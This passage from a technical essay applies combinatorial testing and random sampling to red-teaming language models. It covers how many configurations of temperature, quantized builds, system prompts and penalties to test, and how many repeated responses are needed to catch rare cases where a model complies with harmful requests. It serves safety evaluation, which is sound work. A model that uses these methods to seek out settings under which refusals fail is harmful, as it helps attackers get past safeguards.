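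| Failures | Reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 194 | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 171 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 329 | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | not given | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Collision avoidance (planted) | not given | not given | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |
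| Denial of service | 3,045 | 93 | 99 | 100 | | | |

Very few failures needed six conditions, the maximum found. In the browser data, only one failure did, 0.6% of the total. In the server data, 3.6% did, which must be three or six failures, because the published percentages fit a total of 84 or 168 reports but not 171. (Kuhn and Reilly say they could not classify some reports.) Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, added more data sets, including the MySQL database program and the NeoKylin operating system, and again found no failure that needed more than six conditions.

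Below that maximum, the domains differ widely. One condition was enough to cause 68% of the NASA failures but only 17% of those in network security products. Failures that needed three or more conditions made up 3% of the medical device failures and 38% of the network security failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs, and consider it insufficient for mission-critical software.

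These differences would affect how many failures the 17-row array catches in the running example. If those failures needed as many conditions as the browser's did, the array would catch the 76% that need one or two. It also contains 41% of the valid triples, so it might catch 41% of the failures that need three, for a total of about 84%. With the network security figures, the total would be about 72%.

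### Why so few conditions are enough

One explanation is how programmers write code. Branches in a program, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", determine what it does next. A fault inside that example branch causes a failure only when both conditions hold. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei used data on 7,685 such expressions from the software of five airborne systems. Of these, 74.1% had one variable, 19.6% had two, 4.5% had three, and 1.8% had four or more, with a maximum of 19. The NASA failures follow almost the same distribution.

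Most of the other programs had a larger share of complicated failures than the branches would predict. Testing and use could explain the difference. A fault that needs one condition shows up more often than one that needs four, so developers tend to find and fix it sooner. Suppose faults start out distributed like the avionics branches, and developers then remove 95% of those that need one condition, 75% of those that need two, 40% of those that need three and 15% of the rest. The remaining faults would be 29% one-condition, 38% two-condition, 21% three-condition and 12% more complicated. The removal rates are invented, but the result is much closer to the browser and server data than the original distribution. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn (2016) also combined the distribution of branch conditions with the share of combinations already seen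 in testing, and their model closely reproduced the recorded distributions.

The data on released products fit this explanation less well. If use removes the simple faults, failures in these products should be harder to trigger than failures during development. The network security products fit this prediction, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that the medical devices and a set of commercial operating systems failed under simpler conditions than the development projects did. They also cite the warship USS Yorktown, where a single zero in a database field caused a division error that brought down the ship's network. Differences in size and complexity may matter as much as the amount of testing. Kuhn and Reilly suggest that the browser and server may have been more complex than most of the medical devices.

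### The argument for t-way testing

The rule appeals to testers because it seems to let a short list of tests replace an exhaustive one. The argument has four premises:

1. No failure needs more than t particular levels.
2. Those levels trigger the failure every time, whatever the other settings are.
3. The triggering levels are among the levels the tester chose.
4. The tester recognizes the failure when it occurs.

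A covering array of strength t finds every failure that needs t or fewer levels. At least one row contains the triggering levels together, that row produces the failure, and the tester notices it. This includes failures that need fewer than t levels because an array that covers every triple, for example, also covers every pair.

The failure reports are mainly evidence about how many levels a failure needs. They contradict the first premise for t = 2 in every data set. For ordinary programs, they reasonably support values of t from four to six, the range NIST recommends. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, calls testing at that strength "effectively exhaustive", "within reason", but says it does not guarantee finding every defect. Following the recommendation saves less testing in a small configuration space than in a large one. In the running example,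 six-way coverage requires running all 1,344 configurations.

The premise that the same levels always trigger the failure comes from the mathematical model of testing. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) defines a test as failing if and only if it contains at least one faulty combination. Many bugs behave this way, and developers can reproduce them from written instructions. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) contrasts these "Bohrbugs" with "Mandelbugs", which also depend on indirect factors and are much harder to reproduce. Its analysis suggests that Mandelbugs need more conditions on average. A covering array can find them only if the indirect factors are present during the test. Masking also violates the premise, because a masked level cannot trigger a failure.

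Counting conditions cannot show whether the tester chose the right levels. In the ventilator example, testing at flows of 3, 5 and 10 liters per minute would miss the failure even if the tester tried each flow with every altitude setting. Kuhn and Reilly recognized this problem. Testers have to work out the relevant conditions from the program's specifications, and past bugs may offer little help. Almost every condition in the browser reports appeared in only one report, although the server reports often shared conditions.

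The reports also cannot show how often testers overlook failures, because the database contains only failures that somebody noticed. This is a serious gap when a program gives a plausible wrong answer instead of crashing.

NIST has tested the conclusion directly on at least one system. Kuhn describes 36,626 tests covering every combination of the chosen levels for the Document Object Model, a standard way for programs to interact with the contents of a web page. A pairwise selection of 702 tests found 27 failures, and a three-way selection of 1,342 tests also found 27. A four-way selection of 1,818 tests, 5% of the full set, found all 72. A tester who stopped because the three-way tests found no additional failures would have missed 45. All the selections used the same levels, so the experiment could not reveal failures at values the full set left out.

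### Objections to the rule

Reported failures are a selected sample. The medical device figures leave out 233 recalls because their descriptions had too little detail. Many gave the cause only as "software error". Kuhn and Reilly also acknowledge that the people who reported browser and server bugs may have found mostly the easy ones.

The running example shows how strong this selection could be. The role prompt and the first 4-bit build occur together in 84 of the 1,344 configurations. Only 27 of those also meet a third condition, temperature 1.0, and nine of the 27 meet a fourth, a penalty of 1.2. If people used every configuration equally often, they would encounter the two-condition failure about nine times as often as the four-condition one. The absence of reported seven-condition failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

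Exhaustive experiments avoid this problem because they do not depend on user reports. Besides the web-page tests, one such experiment is *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), which tested every configuration of JHipster, a tool for generating web applications. It found that small t-way samples were effective at finding faults that cause many failures. That is encouraging for common problems, but a red team may care just as much about a fault that appears in only a few configurations.

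The count also depends on how people report bugs and how researchers count the conditions. Apache users often reported all their settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, which would make a bug look more complicated than it was. Mozilla bugs could look simpler than they were, because Kuhn and Reilly counted one condition if a report blamed one function, even though that function might set several others.

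Conditions that require something to be switched off are especially easy to overlook. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) gives an example of a fault that appears to involve two features but depends on four. The same could happen with a language model. Suppose the first 4-bit build helps with a harmful request at temperature 1.0, but only when top-p and top-k are both off. An incident report would probably list only two conditions, the build and the temperature, although the failure needs four. The 17-row array combines that build with that temperature only in row 15, where top-p is 0.7 and top-k is 50, so it would miss the failure.

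Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the program. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Acher and colleagues built more than 95,000 configurations of the Linux kernel. Many builds failed because the machine lacked a tool or other software that an option required. An analyst who attributed these failures to combinations of kernel options would count the wrong conditions.

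Train control software provides the clearest evidence against the rule. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that pairwise tests found 52% of planted faults on average, three-way tests 57%, and four-way tests only 60%. It notes that this conflicts with the earlier studies, but does not treat its own result as conclusive. The conflict may be partly because these programs depend on timing and earlier events. Kuhn and Reilly had excluded most such software from their claims, because a covering array does not control the order of events. The use of planted faults may also matter, since in the collision-avoidance study, too, only about half of the planted faults needed two conditions or fewer. Bug reports cover a selected set of faults and may make failures look simpler than they are, or researchers may plant faults unlike those programmers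 make by accident.

Testing even small combinations of conditions can require many configurations. The Linux kernel, for example, has more than 5,200 options that developers choose when they build it. By the formula given earlier, and ignoring constraints, 74 configurations would be enough to cover every pair of on/off levels, but about 3,550 would be enough to cover every six-way combination. *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) collects 98 bugs that occur in some configurations but not others, taken from repairs to Linux, Apache and two other programs. These are also selected cases, since somebody had found and fixed each one.

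The order of testing also matters when a team cannot finish the list. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) examined a method that picks each new configuration to differ as much as possible from the previous ones. In a public database of configuration bugs, 36.2% of those involving interactions stayed hidden until the tester had inspected at least ten configurations.

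Some working testers have also criticized pairwise testing. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, objected to its reputation as a best practice, although Bach describes combinatorial testing as one of his favorite techniques. On the testing site DevelopSense, a tester recalls planning pairwise tests for a troubled project when it would have been more useful to operate the product and watch what it did. A team can't learn from a covering array whether it is varying the things that matter.

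Arrays of the same strength can differ in what they test. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka generated 100 arrays at each strength for four Windows programs and measured how much of the code they ran. For the text-search program findstr, 24 of the 100 three-way arrays ran less code than the worst pairwise array. For the file-comparison program fc, the best pairwise arrays ran as much code as any array of higher strength. Czerwonka did not measure the faults found, but the results are a reason not to treat strength as a complete measure of a test plan's quality.

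### The premises that language models put in doubt

A language model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth with every setting unchanged, which undermines the premise that the triggering levels cause the failure every time. The judge may also mistake harmful compliance for a refusal, so the tester may not recognize every failure, as the method assumes. The right levels are harder to choose for temperature and system prompts than for an on/off option.

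It is less clear whether the limit on the number of conditions also applies to language models. The software that runs a model contains ordinary branches, such as the switch to greedy decoding at temperature 0, and faults in that code may well need only a few conditions. But a model's tendency to refuse comes from its weights. No programmer wrote a branch that makes it comply when the temperature is 1.0 and the weights are quantized to 4 bits, so the number of conditions in typical software branches gives no reason to expect that refusal depends on only a few settings.

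Kuhn distinguishes two kinds of interaction. In a conventional program, interactions change the path through the code, and the result is a pass or a fail. In traditional experiments, such as crop trials, they raise or lower a measured quantity. The NIST studies counted trigger interactions, in which a failure appears only when several levels occur together. With a language model, the build may instead change how much temperature raises the failure rate, which is an effect interaction. Bug reports from browsers and medical devices contain no information about the size of such effects, so researchers have to measure them on language models.

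## Sampling configurations at random and learning from the sample

A covering array works best when failures depend on only a few settings, and nobody has shown that this is true of refusal. Random sampling does not rely on that assumption. A team that samples configurations at random can calculate how likely its sample is to include a given combination of settings, whatever its size. If the team knows each configuration's chance of selection, it can also estimate the share of all configurations that would fail, including those it never ran.

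### Which distribution to draw from

Uniform sampling gives every valid configuration the same chance of being drawn, which is 1 in 1,344 in the running example. The easiest way is to number the valid configurations and draw numbers at random. Choosing the settings one after another makes some configurations more likely than others. If a program picks one of the four temperatures at random and then picks the other settings from the levels that temperature allows, a quarter of its draws have temperature 0, although only 48 of the 1,344 configurations (3.6%) do. Each temperature-0 configuration is then nine times as likely to be drawn as each configuration at another temperature.

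Another method is to draw a level for every setting independently and discard the invalid results. This samples valid configurations uniformly, and in the running example it discards only 22% of the draws. *Learning Software Configuration Spaces* (2019), a review of the research, notes that the method becomes inefficient when too many draws are invalid, so several studies use a constraint solver to find valid configurations instead. But solvers find some configurations more often than others. *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle* (2012) gives an example with two on/off options, at least one of which must be on. If a solver takes the options in random order and sets each by coin toss unless the constraint forces it on, it turns both on 25% of the time and finds each of the other two solutions 37.5% of the time.

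Even programs designed for uniform sampling can fail at it. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) applied five statistical tests to seven such programs and concluded that only UniGen3 was uniform. SPUR failed even though its algorithm comes with a theoretical guarantee. Smarch, which *t-wise Coverage by Uniform Sampling* (Oh, Gazzillo and Batory) had proposed for large configuration spaces, also failed. A red team with 1,344 configurations can avoid the problem by listing them all.

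A team can also sample from the usage distribution, drawing each configuration in proportion to how often people use it. If 30% of deployments run the developer's defaults, about 30% of the draws will too. This is the right choice for estimating how often ordinary users encounter a failure, but it requires usage data, which developers of open-weight models may have little of. It is less useful for assessing the risk from attackers, who can pick a rare configuration because the model fails under it.

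Other samplers favor combinations that the sample lacks. Baranov, Legay and Meel (2020) do this with weights that adapt as the sample grows. Dissimilarity sampling starts from a random set and replaces configurations to make the set as varied as possible. These methods can cover more combinations in the same number of tests. But the team no longer knows each configuration's chance of selection, so it cannot use the share that fails to estimate the failure rate across the whole space.

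### How many draws it takes to include a combination

Suppose a combination appears in a share $p$ of the configurations. All of $N$ independent draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of including it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N, \qquad \text{which reaches 95\% when} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If we ignore the rule about temperature 0 for now, a particular pair of levels from two four-level settings, such as the role prompt with the first 4-bit build, has $p = 1/16$, and a particular triple from three such settings has $p = 1/64$. Including every pair or triple takes more draws than including a particular one, because the sample could miss any of them.

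| Combinations | Draws for 95% confidence of including a given one | Draws for 95% confidence of including all | Lower bound on array length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 47 | 110 | 16 |
| Triples | 191 | 482 | 64 |

When the temperature rule applies again, 17 configurations drawn uniformly at random include about 133 of the 179 valid pairs on average (75%), while the 17-row array includes all of them.

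This advantage shrinks as the number of settings grows. Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* that, without constraints, random testing converges toward the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. This is probably because an array needs more rows when there are more settings, while the chance that a random sample includes a given combination depends only on $p$ and $N$. With two four-level settings, 17 random draws have a 67% chance of including a given pair. For the 20 ten-level settings mentioned earlier, a pairwise array has 180 rows, and 180 random draws have an 84% chance of including a given pair.

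Arcuri and Briand also point to an advantage of random testing when the budget is tight: it gives a minimum probability of finding a failure, however many conditions the failure needs. In the unconstrained example, 47 draws have a 95% chance of including a given pair, a 52% chance of including a given triple of four-level settings, and a 22% chance of including that triple together with a particular penalty. A team that runs only part of an array has no such minimum unless it chose the rows at random.

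Constraints can greatly reduce these probabilities, and Arcuri and Briand found that random testing can then do arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing. In the running example, temperature 0 occurs with a particular system prompt and build in only three of the 1,344 valid configurations. An array includes this triple by design, but random sampling needs 1,341 independent draws to include it with 95% confidence, or 849 if the team never draws the same configuration twice.

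One remedy is stratified sampling, in which the team divides the space into groups and draws from each. If the team draws a quarter of its configurations from each temperature, the same triple again has a probability of 1/64 and requires 191 draws. To estimate the share of the whole space that fails, the team must then weight each temperature's result by the number of valid configurations at that temperature.

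### What follows when every sampled configuration passes

Suppose a share $q$ of the valid configurations would fail a test. The probability that $N$ uniform draws all pass is $(1-q)^N$. At 95% confidence, a clean sample rules out any $q$ for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves

$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 59 passes and no failures, the team can say that fewer than 5% of the valid configurations fail. After 300, it can say that at most about 1% fail.

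The bound limits how many configurations fail, but not which ones or how badly. In the running example, 5% of the space is 67 configurations, more than the 48 that use greedy decoding (temperature 0). The model could therefore fail at temperature 0 under every system prompt, build and penalty, and still pass all 59 random draws.

The share of configurations that fail also depends on which levels the team chose. If two of the four builds on the list are 4-bit and the team adds a third, 4-bit builds go from half of the space to three fifths. A failure that affects all 4-bit builds then covers a larger share of the space, although the model has not changed.

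The bound holds as stated only if "pass" is a fixed property of the configuration and the test identifies it without error. For example, a configuration might pass if its failure rate on each of 100 chosen prompts is below 1%. The team cannot observe these failure rates directly. If it collects ten responses to a prompt, a configuration with a 5% failure rate on that prompt will produce no harmful responses about 60% of the time.

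If the team instead counts a configuration as passing when none of its sampled responses is harmful, the formula bounds the probability that testing a randomly drawn configuration would reveal a harmful response. With one prompt and ten responses per configuration, 59 tests with no harmful responses put this probability below 5%. Every configuration could still comply with the harmful request once in 200 responses. Bounding the failure rate within one configuration requires a separate calculation.

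The team also has to decide in advance what to do with configurations that crash. If it replaces them with new draws, the bound applies only to the configurations that run.

A covering array gives no such bound, even if every row passes, because its rows weren't drawn with known probabilities. Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) described this difference for software tests in general. Deterministic selection gives qualitative confidence, which depends on how much the tester trusts the selection criterion, while probabilistic selection supports a numerical estimate of reliability for the chosen distribution. If the configurations are drawn from the usage distribution, $3/N$ bounds the share of actual use under failing configurations.

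The developers of JHipster, the web-application generator, used popularity less formally. According to *Test them all, is it worth it?*, they limited their testing to 12 configurations, which they chose using their knowledge of the technologies and anonymous data on what users installed. All 12 passed, but the exhaustive test found that 9,376 of the 26,256 valid configurations (35.7%) failed. The largest group of failing configurations combined the MariaDB database with the build tool Gradle, which fewer than 20% of installations used.

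The developers defended picking popular configurations by hand. They argued that a random sample could miss a problem in a very popular option, which would force an emergency release, whereas a problem in a rare option would not. But because they had not sampled at random, their 12 passes gave no numerical bound on failures, even among their own users. If they had drawn 12 installations at random from complete usage data and all had passed, they could have concluded that fewer than about 22% of installations failed.

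### Random samples against t-way samples

JHipster is one of the few systems on which researchers can check a sampling method against the complete results. Getting the complete results took eight person-months of engineering and 4,376 hours of computing time. Six faults explained 99.1% of the failures. Five of these faults depended on two options and the sixth on four. The table shows how many faults each method found with samples of the same size, averaged over 100 samples for the random and dissimilarity methods.

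| Configurations | t-way sample | Faults found by t-way | By random | By dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | every single level | 2 | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| 41 | pairs | 5 | 4.49 | 4.70 |
| 126 | triples | 6 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| 374 | four-way | 6 | 5.58 | 4.62 |

Random sampling did slightly better at the smallest size and came close at the others. It probably did worse on faults that affected very few configurations. MongoDB combined with social login failed in only 128 configurations, 0.5% of the space, so 41 random draws had an 18% chance of including one of them. The pairwise sample included this combination by design. The three-way sample also found the fault that needed four options, although three-way sampling only guarantees coverage of combinations of up to three.

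Random samples gave better estimates of the share of configurations that fail. Their estimates averaged the true 35.7% at every sample size, although a single sample of 41 configurations was typically off by about eight percentage points. The failure rate was 34% in the pairwise sample and 43% in the four-way sample, even though the four-way sample was nine times as large. It averaged 23% in samples that switched off one option at a time.

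In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016), Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues used 135 known faults from 24 open-source C programs. For each source file, they checked whether a sample included a configuration in which the known fault could appear. They did not run tests to detect the fault, so the results measure only how well the algorithms select configurations.

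The first comparison ignored constraints between options. Random sampling included 124 of the faults on average, or 92%, with 2.6 configurations per file. All the t-way methods included more, and five-way and six-way sampling included every fault, though six-way sampling needed about ten configurations per file. The method with the fewest configurations used two, one with every option on and one with every option off, and still included almost four fifths of the faults.

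Medeiros and colleagues then added the real constraints for 47 faults in the Linux kernel and BusyBox, a collection of Unix utilities. Random sampling now detected 39 of the faults with 4.1 configurations per file, while pairwise sampling detected 33 with 30 per file. The pairwise tool used a shortcut that left out some valid pairs, so it missed faults that a true pairwise array would have detected. Three-way sampling of the Linux kernel ran out of memory at 120 gigabytes.

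These problems came from the size of Linux, which had 293,826 constraint clauses. A red team with six settings and one rule about temperature won't have them. When Medeiros and colleagues replaced the constraints with information about which files each configuration compiles, three-way sampling was feasible again. It covered 42 faults with 3.9 configurations per file, while random sampling covered 41 with 4.2.

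Both studies tested programs in which a configuration either triggers a fault or does not. Their results support random sampling as a serious alternative when a space has many settings or when a t-way generator cannot handle the space's constraints. In a space as small as the running example, an array is easy to generate and covers the pairs that random draws would probably miss.

### Predicting configurations that nobody has run

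Researchers also measure a sample of configurations, fit a statistical model to the results, and use it to predict the results for the rest. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024), a survey of studies that do this with neural networks, found that 79 of 99 chose their configurations at random. It warns that random sampling may under-represent rare option values. In the running example, 59 uniform draws have a 12% chance of containing no greedy configuration, and a model trained on such a sample would have to extrapolate to temperature 0.

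Zine and colleagues applied this approach to language model inference in 2026. They described Hugging Face Transformers using 96 features, most of them single values of a setting, and selected 254 of the roughly 9.37 × 10¹² valid configurations. They chose 77 with YASA and 81 with ICPL, both pairwise algorithms, and 96 with a random generator.

They ran every configuration ten times on each of three models that write code: OpenCoder-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with about 7.6 and 3.1 billion parameters. In each run, the model answered 164 Python problems once each, for a total of 7,620 runs and 1,249,680 prompts. They randomized the order of the runs so that temporary hardware conditions would not coincide with particular configurations. They measured energy use, the time taken, and the share of answers that passed all of a problem's tests.

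Zine and colleagues then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. In the table, the error is the average distance between the predicted and measured values. R² is the share of the variation that the model explained, with 1 meaning perfect prediction.

| Training sample | Energy: error, R² | Time: error, R² | Accuracy: error, R² |
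|---|---|---|---|
| YASA (pairwise) | 12.23 kJ, 0.94 | 27.72 s, 0.93 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| ICPL (pairwise) | 19.59 kJ, 0.74 | 37.77 s, 0.78 | 0.02, 0.97 |
| Random | 15.94 kJ, 0.91 | 32.99 s, 0.91 | 0.02, 0.96 |
| All three combined | 10.05 kJ, 0.95 | 23.78 s, 0.94 | 0.01, 0.99 |

For predicting energy and time, the random sample did better than one pairwise sample and worse than the other, so covering every pair was not enough to make a sample good for prediction. The combined sample did best. Zine and colleagues attribute this to its diversity, but it also contained about three times as many configurations as any single sample. The paper's description suggests that each model was tested on data from its own sampler. If so, the comparison between samplers is weaker still, because some test sets may have been easier to predict than others.

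The near-perfect predictions of accuracy are probably due largely to a few settings with very large effects. One setting prevents the language model from repeating any sequence of tokens of a given length, and code is full of repetition. Switching this rule off raised accuracy by an estimated 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical model can learn an effect of that size from a small sample.

Estimates for pairs of settings were less convincing. Among configurations with greedy decoding, Zine and colleagues attribute a 0.23 gain in accuracy to a top-p of 0.8, although top-p should have no effect under greedy decoding. In the same analysis, a static cache and an encoder repetition penalty of 1.3 have identical estimated effects on energy (13.76 kJ each) and on time. Most likely, the two settings occurred in the same few configurations, so the analysis could not separate their effects. A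 red team that estimates many pairwise effects from a small sample should expect similar problems.

The study did not measure safety, as it sent no harmful requests. It also used no system prompts beyond the original problems and kept the weights at 16-bit precision. About 3% of the generated configurations failed to run, probably because the description of the space lacked some constraints. The study shows that a team can sample real inference settings systematically and predict some of their average effects, but it is still unknown whether refusal is as predictable.

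Predicting rare failures is harder than predicting averages. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request only when three settings, each with four possible values, take one particular combination of values. If every combination of settings is allowed, this happens in 1/64 of configurations. A predictor that labels every configuration safe is then right 98.4% of the time but misses every failure. A random forest also can't predict a failure rate higher than the highest one in its training data, because it averages measured results.

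Learning theory offers a way to calculate how many random tests a predictor needs. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, used it to derive an upper bound on the number of tests needed for a given level of adequacy, and checked the bound on Java code and an autonomous driving system. In the simplest version of such a bound, the team chooses one of $H$ possible rules because it agrees with all $N$ random results. With 95% confidence, the rule is wrong on at most a share

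$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln H + 3}{N}$$

of the configurations. This is the $3/N$ bound with an added cost for choosing the rule after seeing the data. Suppose the candidates are that nothing fails or that one of the 179 valid pairs causes every failure. Then $H = 180$, and the team needs 164 random configurations to bring the error below 5%. As before, the errors could include every configuration at temperature 0.

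### Searching for the worst configuration

A team that wants to find a failure can use early results to choose later tests. It measures a few configurations, fits a predictive model, runs the configuration with the highest predicted failure rate, and repeats with the new result included. A genetic algorithm instead keeps the worst configurations found so far and recombines their levels. Either method may find a serious failure in far fewer tests than random sampling, because it concentrates tests where failures seem likely.

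Such a search relies on earlier results to lead it to a failure. *LLM4Perf* (2025), a study of how to sample configurations for performance models, notes that search-based methods risk settling on a local optimum, a configuration that looks best only in comparison with similar ones. Suppose refusal breaks down only when the role prompt, the first 4-bit build and temperature 1.0 occur together, and looks normal when only two of them are present. The results for those pairs would not lead the search to test all three together.

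Selecting the configuration with the worst result also overstates its failure rate when the results are noisy. If 100 configurations all have a true failure rate of 5% on a prompt, and the team collects ten responses from each, there is a 69% chance that at least one configuration produces three or more harmful responses and so appears to fail at least 30% of the time. The team has to test the apparent worst configuration again with new responses before reporting a rate.

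A confirmed failure proves that at least one configuration is that bad, and others may be worse. If the search finds no failures, the team cannot use the $3/N$ bound, because earlier results determined which configurations it tried. It also cannot claim to have tested all pairs or triples, since most of the search's runs may have tested small variations of one configuration.

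## Failures that happen only some of the time

A covering array specifies which configurations to run, but not how many responses to collect from each. Unless decoding is greedy, the model samples its tokens at random, so one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. If a red team collects too few responses, a configuration can pass even though it contains the combination of settings that causes a failure.

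### How many responses it takes to see a failure

For one prompt under one configuration, the failure rate is the total probability of all harmful responses:

$$q = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. Under greedy decoding, only one response is possible in principle, so $q$ is either 0 or 1. Under random sampling, there are too many possible responses to sum over, so evaluators have to estimate $q$ from a sample. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, point out that even with a top-k of 10, there are up to 10²⁰ possible 20-token responses.

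The calculation for randomly drawn configurations also applies to responses. If each response independently shows the failure with probability $q$, then all $n$ responses miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is small, an evaluator needs about $3/q$ responses for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

| Failure rate | Chance that one response misses it | Chance that ten miss it | Responses for 95% detection |
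|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

A covering array can therefore include a combination of settings and still miss a failure it causes. In the 17-row array, the first 4-bit build is paired with temperature 1.0 only in row 15. Suppose that pair makes the model comply with one particular prompt 1% of the time. Ten responses to the prompt would have only a 10% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% for every prompt in every row would take 299 responses per prompt, or 17 × 100 × 299 = 508,300 in total instead of 17,000. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested that language models may need arrays in which each combination appears several times. The formula gives 29 appearances for a failure rate of 10% and 299 for 1%.

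Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers that appear when it is repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, at a temperature of 0.8 and without a jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a harmful answer. They then collected 100 responses per request, and a judge model following written criteria found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. If every request had the same failure rate, a rate of 0.7% per response would produce that result. At that rate, a test with one response to each of the 50 requests would find no harmful answers about 70% of the time.

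When a test finds no failures, the upper limit used earlier for randomly drawn configurations also applies to responses from one configuration. At 95% confidence, the failure rate $q$ on a prompt is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. After 300 harmless responses, the rate is at most about 1%, but after ten it could still be as high as 26%. If one of the $n$ responses is harmful, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. Each limit covers only one configuration, and more responses are needed for the limits to hold for many configurations at once.

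The responses also have to be independent. If the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every request, all 300 responses may be identical. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, notes that conditions on a shared server can also make responses resemble each other, which makes limits that assume independence too optimistic.

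### More prompts or more responses

A team with a budget of 1,000 responses per configuration could send 1,000 prompts once or 100 prompts ten times. The better choice depends on how much failure rates differ between prompts. If the team draws $N$ prompts at random from a larger population and collects $K$ responses to each, the variance of its estimated average failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]}{K}\right)$$

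where $q_i$ is the failure rate on prompt $i$. The first term comes from the choice of prompts, the second from randomness in the responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same split for evaluations in general. Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

Two hypothetical models each comply in 3% of responses on average. The first fails 3% of the time on every prompt. The second fails 30% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, in percentage points.

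| Plan | Same rate on every prompt | Failures on one prompt in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one response each | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 prompts, ten responses each | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 prompts, one response each | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Using more prompts is never worse in this comparison, and for the second model it nearly halves the error. The only direct measurements here come from a different kind of task, a programming benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in scores, depending on the model, so even repeating each problem without limit would reduce the standard error by only 3% to 23%. Refusal may differ, since many prompts have failure rates near zero.

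The team still needs repeated responses to each prompt to tell the two models apart, because both have the same average failure rate. If users send each prompt 50 times, the first model will fail at least once on 78% of the prompts, and the second on only 10%. If the team wants to know about 100 specific prompts, such as requests for help with particular weapons, rather than a larger population of prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error and only more responses to each prompt will reduce the error.

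Differences between prompts also affect the upper limit. Suppose 100 randomly chosen prompts with three responses each produce no failures. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the second and third responses add no information, so the upper limit on the average failure rate is 3%. Putting 300 into the formula instead of 100 would give 1%, which is too low in this case.

When a team compares two configurations, it should send the same prompts to both. A prompt that is hard to refuse under one configuration is probably hard to refuse under the other, so taking the difference between the two results cancels much of the variation between prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of these paired comparisons in the same way.

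### How often labels change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often repeated responses to the same harmful request receive different labels. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests asked for harmful content directly, without any technique for getting around refusals. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Top-p and top-k were off, and there was no system prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

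A prompt flips if its responses do not all get the same label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that flipped among the five responses at each temperature, and among all 20 responses.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
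| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Labels became less stable as temperature rose, although for Qwen 3 this trend stopped at about 0.3. The last column is higher partly because 20 responses give a prompt more chances to flip. If each response had a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, a prompt would flip in about 23% of sets of five and 64% of sets of 20. Flip percentages are therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of responses per prompt.

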